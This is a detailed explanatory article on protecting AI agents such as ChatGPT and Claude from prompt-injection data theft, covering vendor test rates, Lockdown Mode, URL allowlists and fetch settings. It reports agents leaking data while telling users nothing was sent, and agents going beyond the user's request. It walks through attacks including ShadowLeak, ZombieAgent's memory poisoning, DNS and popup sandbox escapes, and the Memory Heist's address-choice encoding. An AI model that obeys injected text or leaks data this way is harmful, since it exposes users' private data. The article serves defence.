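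That comparison omits OpenAI's newer model, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 8.5 per cent for it after 15 attempts, down from 27.0 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This test used 1,810 attacks and ran the model with safeguards on, whereas Anthropic's models ran without their injection-specific safeguards. The gap between 1.0 and 8.5 per cent is probably real, but the tests were not identical.

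Google has published less. A VentureBeat comparison of the companies' safety documents, which used Anthropic's system card from May 2026, found no prompt injection results from Google for the Gemini 3 series. The 9.2 per cent figure for Gemini 3.7 Flash therefore comes from Gray Swan's test, as reported by a competitor.

| Model and test | Result | What counts as a failure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
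| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 1.0% | A harmful action, including but not only data theft | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 8.5% | The same | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 9.2% | The same | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.1, browser, injection safeguards off | 2.64% of attempts | The injected instruction succeeded | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.1, browser, strongest safeguards on | 0% | The same | Anthropic |
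| GPT-6 Astra, automated attacks | 0.21% of attempts | The agent went beyond the user's request | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, ambiguous office tasks, no injection | 4.5% | Data exfiltration | OpenAI |

The last row is the only one that reports data exfiltration separately, and it does not involve prompt injection. OpenAI gave the model deliberately difficult office tasks, with unclear instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. The exfiltration rate was 4.5 per cent with the default policy on when to ask the user for approval, and 4.3 per cent without it. The policy therefore made no measurable difference, although it had reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 14.1 to 8.8 per cent. An agent that ignores every hostile page may still send a file to the wrong person, and a test that uses only hostile pages would not detect this.

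The browser results are closest to the medical-notes assistant's situation. Anthropic ran 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each, through Claude Cowork, its product for office tasks. With injection safeguards off, 29 attempts succeeded, across ten scenarios. None succeeded with the strongest safeguards, which check what tools return before the model acts on it and can also block dangerous tool calls. Cowork always checks what tools return, so the result without safeguards describes the model rather than the product people use.

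Of the 29 successful attacks, 21 worked against earlier Claude models that were acting as fallbacks for Fable 5.1. The system passes a request to one of these models when Fable 5.1's classifiers flag it as possibly helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An operator should therefore test the complete product, because the model named in the settings may not be the one that reads the hostile page.

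Changes to a test can also change a model's score. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5's earlier rate as 2.0 per cent. By September the rate was 4.8 per cent, on a larger set of attacks and with Anthropic's fallback system in use. The models change too. Anthropic announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

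A particular user's chance of a leak depends on these percentages, and also on how often her agent meets hostile pages, what it can read and how it can send data out. The percentages alone therefore don't give that chance, a point TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes about the rates of roughly 3 to 4 per cent that OpenAI measured for its GPT-5.6 models.

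### What a clean result rules out

The 48 ChatGPT trials without a leak do not show that the leak rate is zero. If each trial has the same probability p of a leak, regardless of what happens in the others, the chance of no leaks in 48 trials is (1 − p)^48. An agent that leaks 2 per cent of the time would therefore have a 38 per cent chance of producing no leaks in 48 trials.

To find an upper bound, one asks how large p could be before a clean result became very unlikely. A conventional 95 per cent interval leaves 2.5 per cent at each end, which gives:

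(1 − p)^48 = 0.025

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/48) ≈ 0.074

The test therefore rules out leak rates above about 7.4 per cent, at the usual level of confidence. Rahman and Kim give the same bound, using a slightly different formula. In the earlier comparison of defences, each defence that leaked nothing was tested in 30 runs, which by the same calculation rules out only rates above about 12 per cent. The allowlist deserves more confidence than those runs alone can justify, because we know how it works.

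A tester who wants to rule out leak rates above 1 per cent would need about 370 trials with no leaks. Even then, the bound would apply only to the pages, settings and model she tested. Testing the agent on one page 370 times gives a precise estimate for that page but almost no information about a page with a better-written injection.

### How small rates grow

Even a low success rate can leave an agent vulnerable, because a single attacker can try many times. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent. Companies have reported rates close to 1 per cent. Anthropic, for example, gave a rate of 1.4 per cent for the older Opus 4.5 in browser use with its improved safeguards.

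The hundred attempts here are encounters with hostile material, not ordinary page visits. If the woman's assistant opens a hundred pages a month and nearly all are harmless, her monthly risk is far lower. But a stranger who knows her email address can raise that risk by sending her as many hostile messages as he likes.

Real attempts are rarely independent. When an attacker repeats an attack, the 63 per cent can be too high, because a defence that stops it once will often stop it again. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 when the model controlled a computer screen without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 78 per cent by the eighth, but the actual test took 200 attempts to reach 78.6 per cent. The browser results for Fable 5.1 are similar. If the 2.64 per cent had applied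 equally and independently to every attempt, about 26 of the 110 scenarios should have had at least one success. Only ten did, because some scenarios were easy to attack and most held every time.

Against an adaptive attacker, who learns from each failure and changes the next attempt, the calculation instead underestimates the risk. The 63 per cent figure was calculated as if the hundredth attempt were no more likely to succeed than the first. Even simple rewording can raise the success rate above the calculated one. In the paraphrase experiment on GPT-4o, a success rate of 52 per cent per wording would give an 89 per cent chance of at least one success in three independent attempts, but trying three different paraphrases succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

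An attacker with more time to prepare can succeed far more often. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, and Anthropic reports that 2.68 per cent of its attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with injection safeguards off. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and 90.93 per cent of its attempts succeeded against the same model in the same scenarios. With safeguards on, the stronger attacker still succeeded in 18.21 per cent of attempts, and at least once in every scenario.

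Anthropic regards this test as deliberately permissive, since the attacker trained on the same scenarios it used and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up, and repeated failures may expose them. But many people use the same few products, so attackers can practise on their own accounts before targeting a victim. The victim's agent might then meet only one hostile page, which has already worked in practice. In that case, neither the 1 per cent nor the 63 per cent describes the victim's risk, and protection depends on whether the agent could send the data out at all.

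## Running an agent without outbound access

The surest way to stop a misled agent from sending data out is a no-egress posture, in which the operator configures the agent and its tools to send nothing to outside systems. The agent works from files the user uploads and from cached pages, which are copies of web pages that the provider collected earlier and keeps on its own servers.

A hostile page can still mislead the woman's assistant in this configuration. The assistant again calls web fetch with an address on the attacker's site that contains a line from her medical file. The provider's software looks for that address only among its stored copies, finds none, and reports that the page is unavailable, so the attacker's server receives no request to log.

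Running an agent without outbound access removes outbound communication from the lethal trifecta. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, considers this by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the system much less useful. He also favours restrictions that don't depend on an AI's judgement, because a sufficiently devious attack can subvert it. Blocking outbound access protects a user's data only from outsiders, since the provider still receives everything the user types and uploads.

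### What Lockdown Mode turns off

ChatGPT offers a version of this approach as an optional setting called Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for organisations' accounts, including ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI then intended it for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said most people did not need it. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones. OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, recommends it more broadly to people and organisations that handle sensitive data, which would include someone with a medical file.

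OpenAI describes the restrictions as deterministic, meaning that ordinary software applies them every time, whatever the model does. The company turned some features off completely because it could not guarantee their safety this way.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on | Way out that this closes |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only | Web addresses that contain private data |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web | Image requests to an attacker's server |
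| Deep Research, which carries out long web investigations | Off | The route that ShadowLeak used |
| Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT operates websites | Off | Page visits and form entries on live sites |
| Canvas, an editor for documents and code | The user cannot approve network access for code | Requests from code that the model wrote |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse | Requests to an address that the model chose |

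Users can still upload documents and pictures, and ChatGPT can still generate images.

Willison concludes from the existence of Lockdown Mode that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI has other safeguards in ordinary use, including checks on web addresses that might carry private data. But with Lockdown Mode off, users rely on those checks to catch a bad request, whereas the mode's cached browsing never makes the request.

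### What it leaves unchanged

With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT still keeps memories and accepts uploaded files, and users can still share their conversations. The setting also doesn't change whether OpenAI may train its models on those conversations. Memory matters most here because, according to the security company Tenable, ChatGPT's memory feature is on by default and the model considers memories before each response. The woman's name, city and employer would still be in the context of a locked chat.

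A user with a personal account can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat from the message box. Her saved memories carry over to that chat and may include details that ChatGPT saved while the mode was on. If she keeps the mode on for conversations about her health but turns it off for one about a holiday, the holiday conversation may still have her diagnosis in its context. To prevent this, she has to delete the memory or turn the memory feature off separately.

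Users can also turn off Lockdown Mode by accident. Turning on ChatGPT's Developer Mode disables it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*.

The setting does not cover Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Developers control its network access with a separate switch, which comes with an allowlist and a warning label. Its web search has its own setting. *Codex CLI Web Search Integration and Knowledge-Augmented Agents* (Vaughan, 2026) describes three options for the command-line version: cached results (the default), live results, or no search.

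For developers who build their own agents on OpenAI's models, the default is the opposite. OpenAI's web search tool uses the live internet unless the developer turns that off, according to documentation from tidyverse, a collection of open-source software for data analysis. An employee could therefore have Lockdown Mode on in ChatGPT while a coding agent on her own computer has access to the same documents and an open internet connection.

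### Connected apps

In ChatGPT, an app connects to another service, such as a mailbox or a cloud drive. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks apps' live access and "write actions" (changes to the other service) when these conflict with its protections. As a result, ChatGPT's personal finance and shopping features stop working.

When Lockdown Mode reached personal accounts, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported that apps could use data they had already synced, but that the mode blocked all live access and write actions. OpenAI's current wording is less clear because it leaves room for exceptions, so a user may have to try an action to find out whether it still works.

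In workspaces that an organisation manages, administrators choose which apps and actions to allow in Lockdown Mode, which does not automatically disable every app. Two organisations can therefore both have the mode on and face quite different risks. OpenAI ranks the choices by how easily they could leak data.

| Action | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|
| Reading or writing through an app the organisation does not trust | High risk |
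| Writing through a trusted app when outsiders might see the result | High risk |
| Writing through a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result | Medium risk, but higher than reading |
| Reading through a trusted app | Medium risk |
| Searching an index that administrators manage | Medium risk |

OpenAI rates none of these as low risk. Even a trusted, read-only app can give the agent private data that then leaks by another route. An index avoids some live requests but may contain sensitive material. OpenAI doesn't explain why it puts reading through an untrusted app in the highest risk category. It's probably because reading involves sending a request, which lets whoever runs the service see the agent's search terms.

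The rating of a write action depends on who can see the result. This test is sensible, but an administrator may struggle to apply it in advance. A calendar entry is visible only to its owner until someone adds an outside guest, and one permission may cover both kinds of entry. A folder that only colleagues can open today may be shared with an outside guest next month. OpenAI advises against enabling a write action unless the administrator can confirm that a malicious actor could not see its effect. Applied strictly, that advice would rule out most tools for sending mail or invitations.

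### How an injection can still distort the answer

Lockdown Mode does not stop hostile instructions from reaching the model. A cached copy of a hostile page can contain the same hidden text as the original, and so can an uploaded file that came from a stranger. The hidden sixth problem in Howard's algebra quiz, for example, changed the assistants' answers without needing to send data out.

Suppose the woman asks whether an article about a new treatment applies to her, and hidden text in the article leads the assistant to leave out the side effects that matter in her case. The answer would read well. Network logs would look normal because the attack changes only the answer. Before deciding on treatment, she would need to check the important claims against the article or ask her doctor.

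A distorted answer can also persuade the user to send the data herself. The agent might recommend that she email her test results to a supposed specialist, or fill in a form on a site it describes as her clinic's. OpenAI's list of Lockdown Mode restrictions covers images but does not mention ordinary links in answers, so her inventory should list links as "unknown" even when the mode is on.

### What "isolated" left open

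Blocking an agent's outbound access works only if the block covers every route, and providers can miss one. OpenAI described the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code as unable to make direct outbound requests. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, 2026) showed that ordinary internet connections failed, as OpenAI intended, but that the sandbox could still look up site names, the step in which a computer finds the numerical address for a name. These lookups reached servers outside the sandbox and could carry private data out.

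The attack began when a user pasted in a malicious prompt or opened a custom version of ChatGPT built to steal data. In one demonstration, the custom version acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results containing the patient's name, described some symptoms and asked for help. ChatGPT gave its assessment as usual, while the researchers' server received both the assessment and the patient's identity. The assessment may be more sensitive than the file because it contains a conclusion the laboratory results did not state.

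The user saw no warning or request for approval. When asked, ChatGPT said it had not sent the data anywhere. According to Check Point Research, the model assumed the sandbox could not send data out, so it did not recognise the transfer. An agent's own account of where data went is poor evidence because it may rest on the same mistaken assumption as the security design.

OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and completed the fix on 20 February 2026, before the disclosure. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously.

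Check Point found a different gap in September. OpenAI supplied the extra software packages that code sometimes needs through an internal service, so that the sandboxes would not need the internet. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, sandboxes belonging to different accounts could reach this service, and one could read information that another had left there. The researchers used it to pass a victim's Gmail data to a second ChatGPT account. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) points out that the attack did not need a server outside OpenAI to receive the data. A monitor at the edge of OpenAI's network could therefore have missed it. OpenAI has since shut down the service.

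The third case was a bypass of Lockdown Mode itself. When ChatGPT writes code for a web page, it can show a preview in a sandbox that limits contact with outside systems. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes Check Point's finding that pop-up windows from this preview could escape both the sandbox and Lockdown Mode. In one of ChatGPT's desktop apps, a malicious custom version of ChatGPT could send out the chat history without the user clicking anything.

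OpenAI fixed this flaw on 18 September by removing the preview's permission to open pop-ups, and Check Point disclosed it on 5 November. Duggan (2026), in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*, notes that Check Point retested the fix successfully and reported no real-world exploitation. He advises organisations to record Lockdown Mode as a reduction in risk, not a guarantee. OpenAI also warns on its help page of remaining risk from apps, unexpected combinations of features and new techniques.

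These leaks went through a name lookup, a package service and a preview window rather than the web browsing tool, and an operator might never think to include such channels in an inventory. Still, they are not a good reason to leave live browsing on. Each attack needed a flaw in a particular component, which OpenAI could fix for everyone at once, but with live browsing a misled agent can leak data through a feature working as designed.

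### Checking a no-egress claim

An operator who reads that an agent is "isolated" or "offline" should find out which parts of the system the word covers. The provider's documentation may answer this for some parts, and the operator can test others with made-up data.

1. Which products and apps does the setting cover? The answer should name the web, desktop and mobile versions, and any coding agent on the same account.
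2. Does web access use cached pages or the live web, and which is the default? The operator should also ask what happens when a page is missing from the cache. If the provider's crawler later visits addresses that agents requested, data in an address could still reach an attacker after a delay.
3. Where do search terms go? Search can disclose data even if the agent never opens a result. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the web search tool relies on Bing, and Microsoft states that its data protection addendum does not apply to data sent there.
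4. Can code in the sandbox look up outside names or install packages? A test that only tries to open a web page would have passed ChatGPT's sandbox before the February fix.
5. Which internal services can the sandbox reach, and can other accounts reach them too? An outside customer can rarely test this and will usually have to ask the provider.
6. What happens when the app displays an answer? Images, links, page previews and pop-up windows all need checking, because the user's own computer may make the request.
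7. Which connected apps can still read or write, and who can see the results? This includes messaging services that create link previews.
8. Who can turn the setting off, and for how long? On a managed account, the operator should find out whether individual users can make exceptions.
9. When did someone last test it? ChatGPT gained its page preview in February 2026, the same month in which OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, so a list of routes can become outdated quickly.

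If the provider cannot answer a question about a supporting service, the operator should record the answer as "unknown" and avoid giving that agent data that would cause serious harm if leaked.

### What the restriction costs

Without outbound access, the agent can't research a subject on the live web, operate a website, make a booking or download a data file for analysis. On personal accounts, it may also lose live access to mail and documents.

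Outdated information in cached pages can be hard to notice. OpenAI says cached search, which it calls offline web search, suits stable research but not work that needs current information, guaranteed access to a particular page, or evidence fit for an audit. If a user asks for a specific URL, ChatGPT can read the page only if a cached copy exists. OpenAI refreshes pages on different schedules, and results may not include the date of the copy, according to OpenAI guidance quoted by Search Engine Roundtable. A cached page about a medicine could therefore predate a new safety warning without the reader knowing.

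Firecrawl, which sells live web data, reports that Codex once searched its cache for help with a software library and produced detailed, confident instructions that were all wrong, because the library had changed three weeks earlier. Firecrawl has a commercial interest in this story, and one anecdote can't establish how often such errors occur. But the mechanism is plausible, and the agent had no way to detect that its source was out of date.

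OpenAI's announcement and help page include no measurement of how much less useful ChatGPT becomes in Lockdown Mode. An organisation could roughly estimate this by running fifty typical requests that contain no private data, with the mode on and off, and comparing how many ChatGPT completes correctly. The requests would need to include some questions whose answers changed recently, because otherwise a stale answer could pass as correct.

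| Task | Without outbound access |
|---|---|
| Summarise a document the user already has | Works with an upload |
| Draft a letter from notes | Works, but the user sends it herself |
| Research a settled subject | Usually works, though sources may be undated |
| Read one particular page | Works if a copy is cached; otherwise the user supplies the text |
| Check prices, timetables or recent safety warnings | Unreliable, so the user should check the live source |
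| Establish what a page said on a given day | Unsuitable, because the copy may have no date |
| Book, buy or send something | Does not work |

Running an agent without outbound access suits people who mostly want help with material they already have, such as a lawyer reviewing contracts or a doctor drafting letters from case notes. They lose little by it, and a leak of their material often can't be undone. It works poorly for a travel planner or a market analyst, who would probably keep turning outbound access back on, restoring the original risk each time.

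### The medical-notes assistant without outbound access

Suppose the woman's assistant has a setting that works like Lockdown Mode on a personal account. With the setting on, web fetch reads only cached pages, and the chat window doesn't load outside images. If the setting blocks all write actions, the assistant also can't send mail or invitations, or change who can open her files. It can still draft letters for her to copy into her mail program. Since it no longer needs a mail key, she can cancel the one it has.

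Telegram's servers request link previews, so a setting in the assistant may not stop those requests. She can turn previews off for the assistant's messages, or stop using Telegram for anything that involves her health. She also deletes the memories she doesn't want included in every conversation, and uploads the medical file when she needs it instead of leaving the whole folder connected.

If she asks for a summary of a web page and the assistant can't find a cached copy, the quickest solution is to turn the setting off for that chat, but this would let the assistant make live requests while it has both her memories and a stranger's text in its context. It is safer for her to open the page in her own browser, save the text and upload it. Her browser contacts the site, but she chose the address before the assistant had read anything, so the address contains nothing from her medical file.

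The page may still mislead the assistant, and the summary may be wrong. An undiscovered flaw could also let data out. But the attacker would now need such a flaw, or her unwitting help, to obtain her diagnosis, whereas a single web request was enough before.

She will notice the drawback when she asks the assistant whether her clinic has appointments this week, because a cached page won't show current openings. She can check the clinic's site herself, which takes a minute, or switch from the strict setup to rules that let the assistant open a few live pages.

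## Limiting which web addresses the agent may open

To find out whether her clinic has appointments this week, the woman needs an assistant that can open a live page. The assistant's operator can still limit which addresses web fetch will open. One common rule permits only sites on a list. OpenAI uses a different rule in ChatGPT, permitting addresses already found by an independent crawler, a program that explores the web and records pages. Anthropic's web fetch tool permits addresses already in the conversation.

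Ordinary software applies all three rules, and each would block the leak described at the start, in which the address contained a line from the medical file. The attacker's site would not be on the list, no crawler would have seen the address, and the address would not have appeared in the conversation before the model wrote it. Researchers have found gaps in all three rules, and the gaps differ from rule to rule.

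### Permitting only listed sites

Anthropic's tool accepts either a list of permitted domains or a list of blocked ones, but not both in one request. The permitted list is much safer, because a blocked list still lets the agent open any hostile site that nobody has thought to block. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, considered the permitted list much stronger than the tool's other protections, as long as none of the listed sites could pass data to an attacker, but he called choosing such sites "a tricky proposition".

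OpenAI warns that if the software checks only the first domain, an attacker can sometimes use a redirect on a trusted site to send the request elsewhere. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes an address on Anthropic's claude.com that would forward visitors to any site. To catch such redirects, the software has to check each new destination before contacting it. Unofficial documentation hosted by Mintlify describes a suitable design in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When a page redirects to another host, the fetch tool stops and reports the new address. The model then has to make a second request, which the software can check like any other.

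An entry on the list may also cover more than the operator intended. In Anthropic's tool, listing a domain includes its subdomains, so an entry for a hosting service that gives each customer a subdomain would allow every customer's site. Developers can avoid this by listing only part of a site. Even a narrow entry is unsafe if the attacker can collect data from the permitted site, as happened in a January 2026 attack on Claude Cowork that Willison lists.

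Some letters from other alphabets look identical to Latin ones, so a domain with a Cyrillic "а" can pass for a familiar shop's. A person who copies a name from an email into the list might add the lookalike by mistake, though software that compares names exactly will not confuse the two. Programs also differ in how they convert unusual characters. Anthropic advises developers to use names in plain ASCII (basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation) where they can, test their filters with lookalikes, and audit the list regularly.

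The list also has to apply where the request starts. A company may already have an allowlist on its own network, but Radware's advisory *ShadowLeak* (2025) points out that it has no effect on requests from the AI provider's servers. For web fetch, the operator therefore needs an allowlist in the provider's tool.

A list of allowed domains suits an agent with a narrow job, such as answering questions from three suppliers' manuals. The woman could list her clinic's site, and a leak to the clinic's logs would matter less than most because the clinic already has her records. But if she asks about a new treatment, the useful pages may be on hospital, journal and charity sites she has never heard of. OpenAI argues that overly strict rules produce frequent warnings, which can train people to click through them without thinking. If she approves every site the assistant requests, she will eventually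 approve a hostile one.

### How ChatGPT's earlier rules failed

OpenAI's current rule followed several weaker ones. In June 2025, the security company Radware reported ShadowLeak, its email attack on Deep Research. ChatGPT already restricted the addresses of images in its answers, but Radware's technical report *ShadowLeak* found no comparable limit on the pages that Deep Research opened itself.

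At first, the model refused direct requests to send personal data, and when it did open the attacker's address, it sometimes left the data out. According to the advisory, a simple instruction with a plain address worked about half the time. Radware reworked the email several times before the attack succeeded in every test. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025.

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it received them, which prevented it from writing private data into an address. In *ZombieAgent*, Radware describes how it got round this rule by September. A hostile email supplied a set of ready-made addresses, each standing for a small piece of data. ChatGPT conveyed the private text by opening particular addresses unaltered, which the rule allowed.

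The attack could start when a user asked for ordinary help with her inbox or uploaded a malicious file. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* adds that other applications connected to ChatGPT could deliver the instructions. Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (Goodin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT would afterwards open a link from an email only if the link was in a well-known public index or the user had provided it.

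ZombieAgent could also persist across conversations. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat that had already used a connected app, but Radware found that ChatGPT could still use memory first and a connected app afterward. An uploaded file could plant instructions in memory that ChatGPT would carry out before answering each later message. Radware also used this access to alter a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful medical advice. Restricting web addresses would not have prevented this harm, because it required no outbound request.

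Radware's advisory *ZombieAgent* (2026) argues that vendors' protections are mostly rules written in response to known attacks, and that attackers can obey the rules and still take the data. Instead, it recommends monitoring what the agent does. Radware sells products for this purpose, but the sequence of events supports its criticism. However, the specific weakness of the exact-address rule was that a stranger could supply the addresses, and a better rule can deal with much of that.

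### Permitting only addresses that are already public

OpenAI described its public-address check in January 2026. The principle is that an address found on the open web, independently of any user's conversation, is much less likely to contain that user's private data. The crawler that collects these addresses has no access to conversations, accounts or personal data.

The check has three steps.

1. The agent is about to load a page or an image automatically.
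2. Software compares the full address with the crawler's records. A match on the domain alone is not enough.
3. If the address matches, the agent loads it. If it doesn't, the software either tells the agent to try a different site or shows the user a warning and waits for her decision.

The warning tells the user that the link is not verified, that it may share information from her conversation with another site, and that she should make sure she trusts it. She can see the address and choose whether to copy or open it. She will probably notice if the address contains her diagnosis in plain words, but if the model has disguised the text, it may look like the long strings of characters in many ordinary links. OpenAI advises leaving the link alone if anything looks wrong, and asking for another source or a summary.

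Some harmless addresses will also fail the check. Links to a privately shared document or to a clinic's booking page for one patient may never appear on the public web. The crawler may not yet have found a page published this morning. In these cases the user must decide whether the address is safe to open, often while in a hurry to read the page.

OpenAI claims only that the check helps prevent the agent from quietly leaking user data through the web addresses it fetches. The page may still contain false information, hostile instructions or attempts to manipulate the user. OpenAI describes the check as one layer among several, alongside training against prompt injection, monitoring and continued attempts by its own testers to break the system.

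Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he calls the new rule "a significant improvement" but not a complete solution. An attacker can still offer the agent a choice among addresses if the crawler has already recorded all of them. Rehberger thinks anyone with a fairly large website or blog probably has enough recorded pages to do this. He notes that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges the weakness.

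He suggests two further restrictions. The software could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, so that a repeated visit sends no new request, or it could refuse to open the same address twice in a session. Either would make a leak harder, though some data could still get out. He had not checked whether OpenAI already did either.

Rehberger also worries that some teams at OpenAI may not apply the check. The company introduced an earlier check for addresses in December 2023 but left it out of some places, including its macOS and iOS apps. Researchers could also get past the earlier check where it was present. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes a bypass that exposed past conversations to whoever wrote a web page or document. Operators should therefore test each app their organisation uses, because a result from the web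 version may not apply to the others.

### Permitting only addresses already in the conversation

Anthropic's web fetch tool does not depend on a public index. It opens an address only if that address has already appeared in the conversation, so Claude can't compose a new one. Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, the Chinese edition of the tool's documentation, gives the current rule for developers. By default, it accepts addresses from three sources:

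- the user's messages
- results from tools that the developer's own application runs
- results from earlier web searches and web fetches.

The tool refuses an address that appears only in Claude's own output or only in the operator's instructions. It also refuses addresses that come only from other tools on Anthropic's servers, such as code execution.

An address can meet this rule even if the user never chose it. Willison pointed out in 2025 that many applications paste strangers' text into the user's message, which makes any link in that text allowed. The same is true of links in an email if the mail reader runs in the developer's application. Some tools also repeat their input, for example in an error message, and Anthropic warns that by default this makes a repeated address allowed even if Claude wrote it.

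The current tool also refuses addresses that seem to contain a password or key, unless that credential appears in the operator's instructions or the text of the user's own message. This somewhat protects the woman's mail key, but probably does nothing to protect her home city or diagnosis.

### The Memory Heist

Ayush Paul's attack on Claude used the third source, the results of earlier fetches. According to dyb's *The Read-Only Lie*, Paul published it as "The Memory Heist" on 9 July 2026. He had built a website for an imaginary coffee shop, but when Claude visited, the site instead showed a fake security check that asked for details about the user. Claude followed a series of links on the site, each conveying a small part of the answer, and Paul could read the user's name, home city and employer from the requests.

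All of these addresses came from pages Claude had already fetched, and *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) explains that the tool allowed it to follow such links. ZombieAgent had exploited almost the same gap in ChatGPT ten months earlier. In both attacks, the rule stopped the model from writing its own addresses but let an attacker supply a set for it to choose from.

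The site showed the hostile page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. If the woman had checked the link in her own browser first, she would have seen a coffee shop's web page.

Anthropic confirmed the problem but paid no reward, saying it had already found the flaw internally. It then removed web fetch's ability to follow links found inside fetched pages. This makes research harder, because Claude can read an article that the user links to but can't go straight from there to the study the article cites. The user has to paste in the study's address, or Claude has to find the study through a search.

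Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026) describes reproducing the attack on a test agent the lab had built. The agent had been set up to follow instructions on web pages and complete any verification steps, so the result is little evidence of how often a commercial assistant would comply. But it does show that this method can leak more than a name. The agent leaked a service key from its memory through a long series of requests, one or two seconds apart, while the user saw only a normal answer.

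The lab also describes variants in which the agent infers a fact its memory doesn't state, such as the user's home city from the name of an event the user attended. Even if the woman deleted the memory that names her city, the agent might still be able to infer it from others.

### The settings developers need to change

Anthropic's fix applies to Claude's chat product, but the current documentation for its developer tool still lists earlier fetch results as a permitted source of addresses by default. An agent built with the tool can therefore follow links from page to page unless the developer prevents it. Anthropic has added settings that control each source separately.

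| Setting | What it does | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `allowed_domains` | Limits fetches to listed sites | No list |
| `max_uses` | Limits the number of fetches in one turn, including failed ones | No limit |
| `user_input`, in `url_sources` | Accepts or ignores addresses in the user's messages | Accepts them |
| `client_tool_results`, in `url_sources` | Accepts or ignores addresses from the application's own tools, all together or tool by tool | Accepts them all |
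| `server_tool_results`, in `url_sources` | Accepts or ignores addresses from web search, web fetch or both | Accepts both |

To block the route Paul used, a developer can set `server_tool_results` to accept addresses only from web search. A setting can list either the tools to accept or the tools to exclude. For tools in the application, listing the ones to accept is safer because any tool added later stays excluded until someone approves it.

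Claude Managed Agents, another Anthropic product for developers, has web fetch on by default and does not offer `max_uses`. Developers can still limit which domains it may fetch from.

Anthropic's English documentation from June 2026, just before Paul published his attack, warned that "there is still residual risk that should be carefully considered". It suggested that developers worried about leaks turn web fetch off, limit the number of fetches, or restrict the tool to known safe domains. The newer Chinese edition omits this warning, but the advice still applies because fetched pages remain a default source of allowed addresses.

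### Why choosing an address can disclose data

A site's owner can see which pages a visitor opens. Suppose a hostile page gets the agent to open one of two links to the owner's site, depending on whether the user has diabetes. Both addresses are public and neither contains anything about her, but the owner can learn whether she has diabetes by seeing which one the agent opened.

With more links, a choice can disclose more. If the agent can choose among n addresses and makes k requests, and the attacker can see their order, the number of different messages is:

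n × n × … × n = n^k

Three requests, each to one of ten addresses, can encode 1,000 different messages, enough to identify one diagnosis on a list of 1,000. In practice the attacker may learn less, because the model can make mistakes and requests can arrive out of order. Using cached pages, as Lockdown Mode does, avoids the problem.

Capping the number of fetches protects keys much better than notes. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so an agent choosing among ten addresses would need 39 requests to convey it. Three requests would reveal only a tiny part of the key, but they could reveal the whole diagnosis, because there are far fewer plausible diagnoses than possible keys. Even a single request can leak some information, since the agent still chooses among ten addresses.

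Refusing repeat visits has a similarly modest effect. With ten addresses and three requests, it reduces the number of possible messages from 1,000 to 10 × 9 × 8 = 720.

Anthropic's cap on fetches also restarts with each turn, so a cap of three allows 30 fetches in a ten-turn conversation. An instruction planted in memory, as in ZombieAgent, could spread a leak over many conversations. Fetches that Claude runs from code can also go uncounted when a turn spans several requests to Anthropic. An operator who relies on a cap should therefore look for long runs of requests to one unfamiliar site. An agent reading a manual page by page will produce the same pattern, so someone has to check the addresses before deciding whether data leaked.

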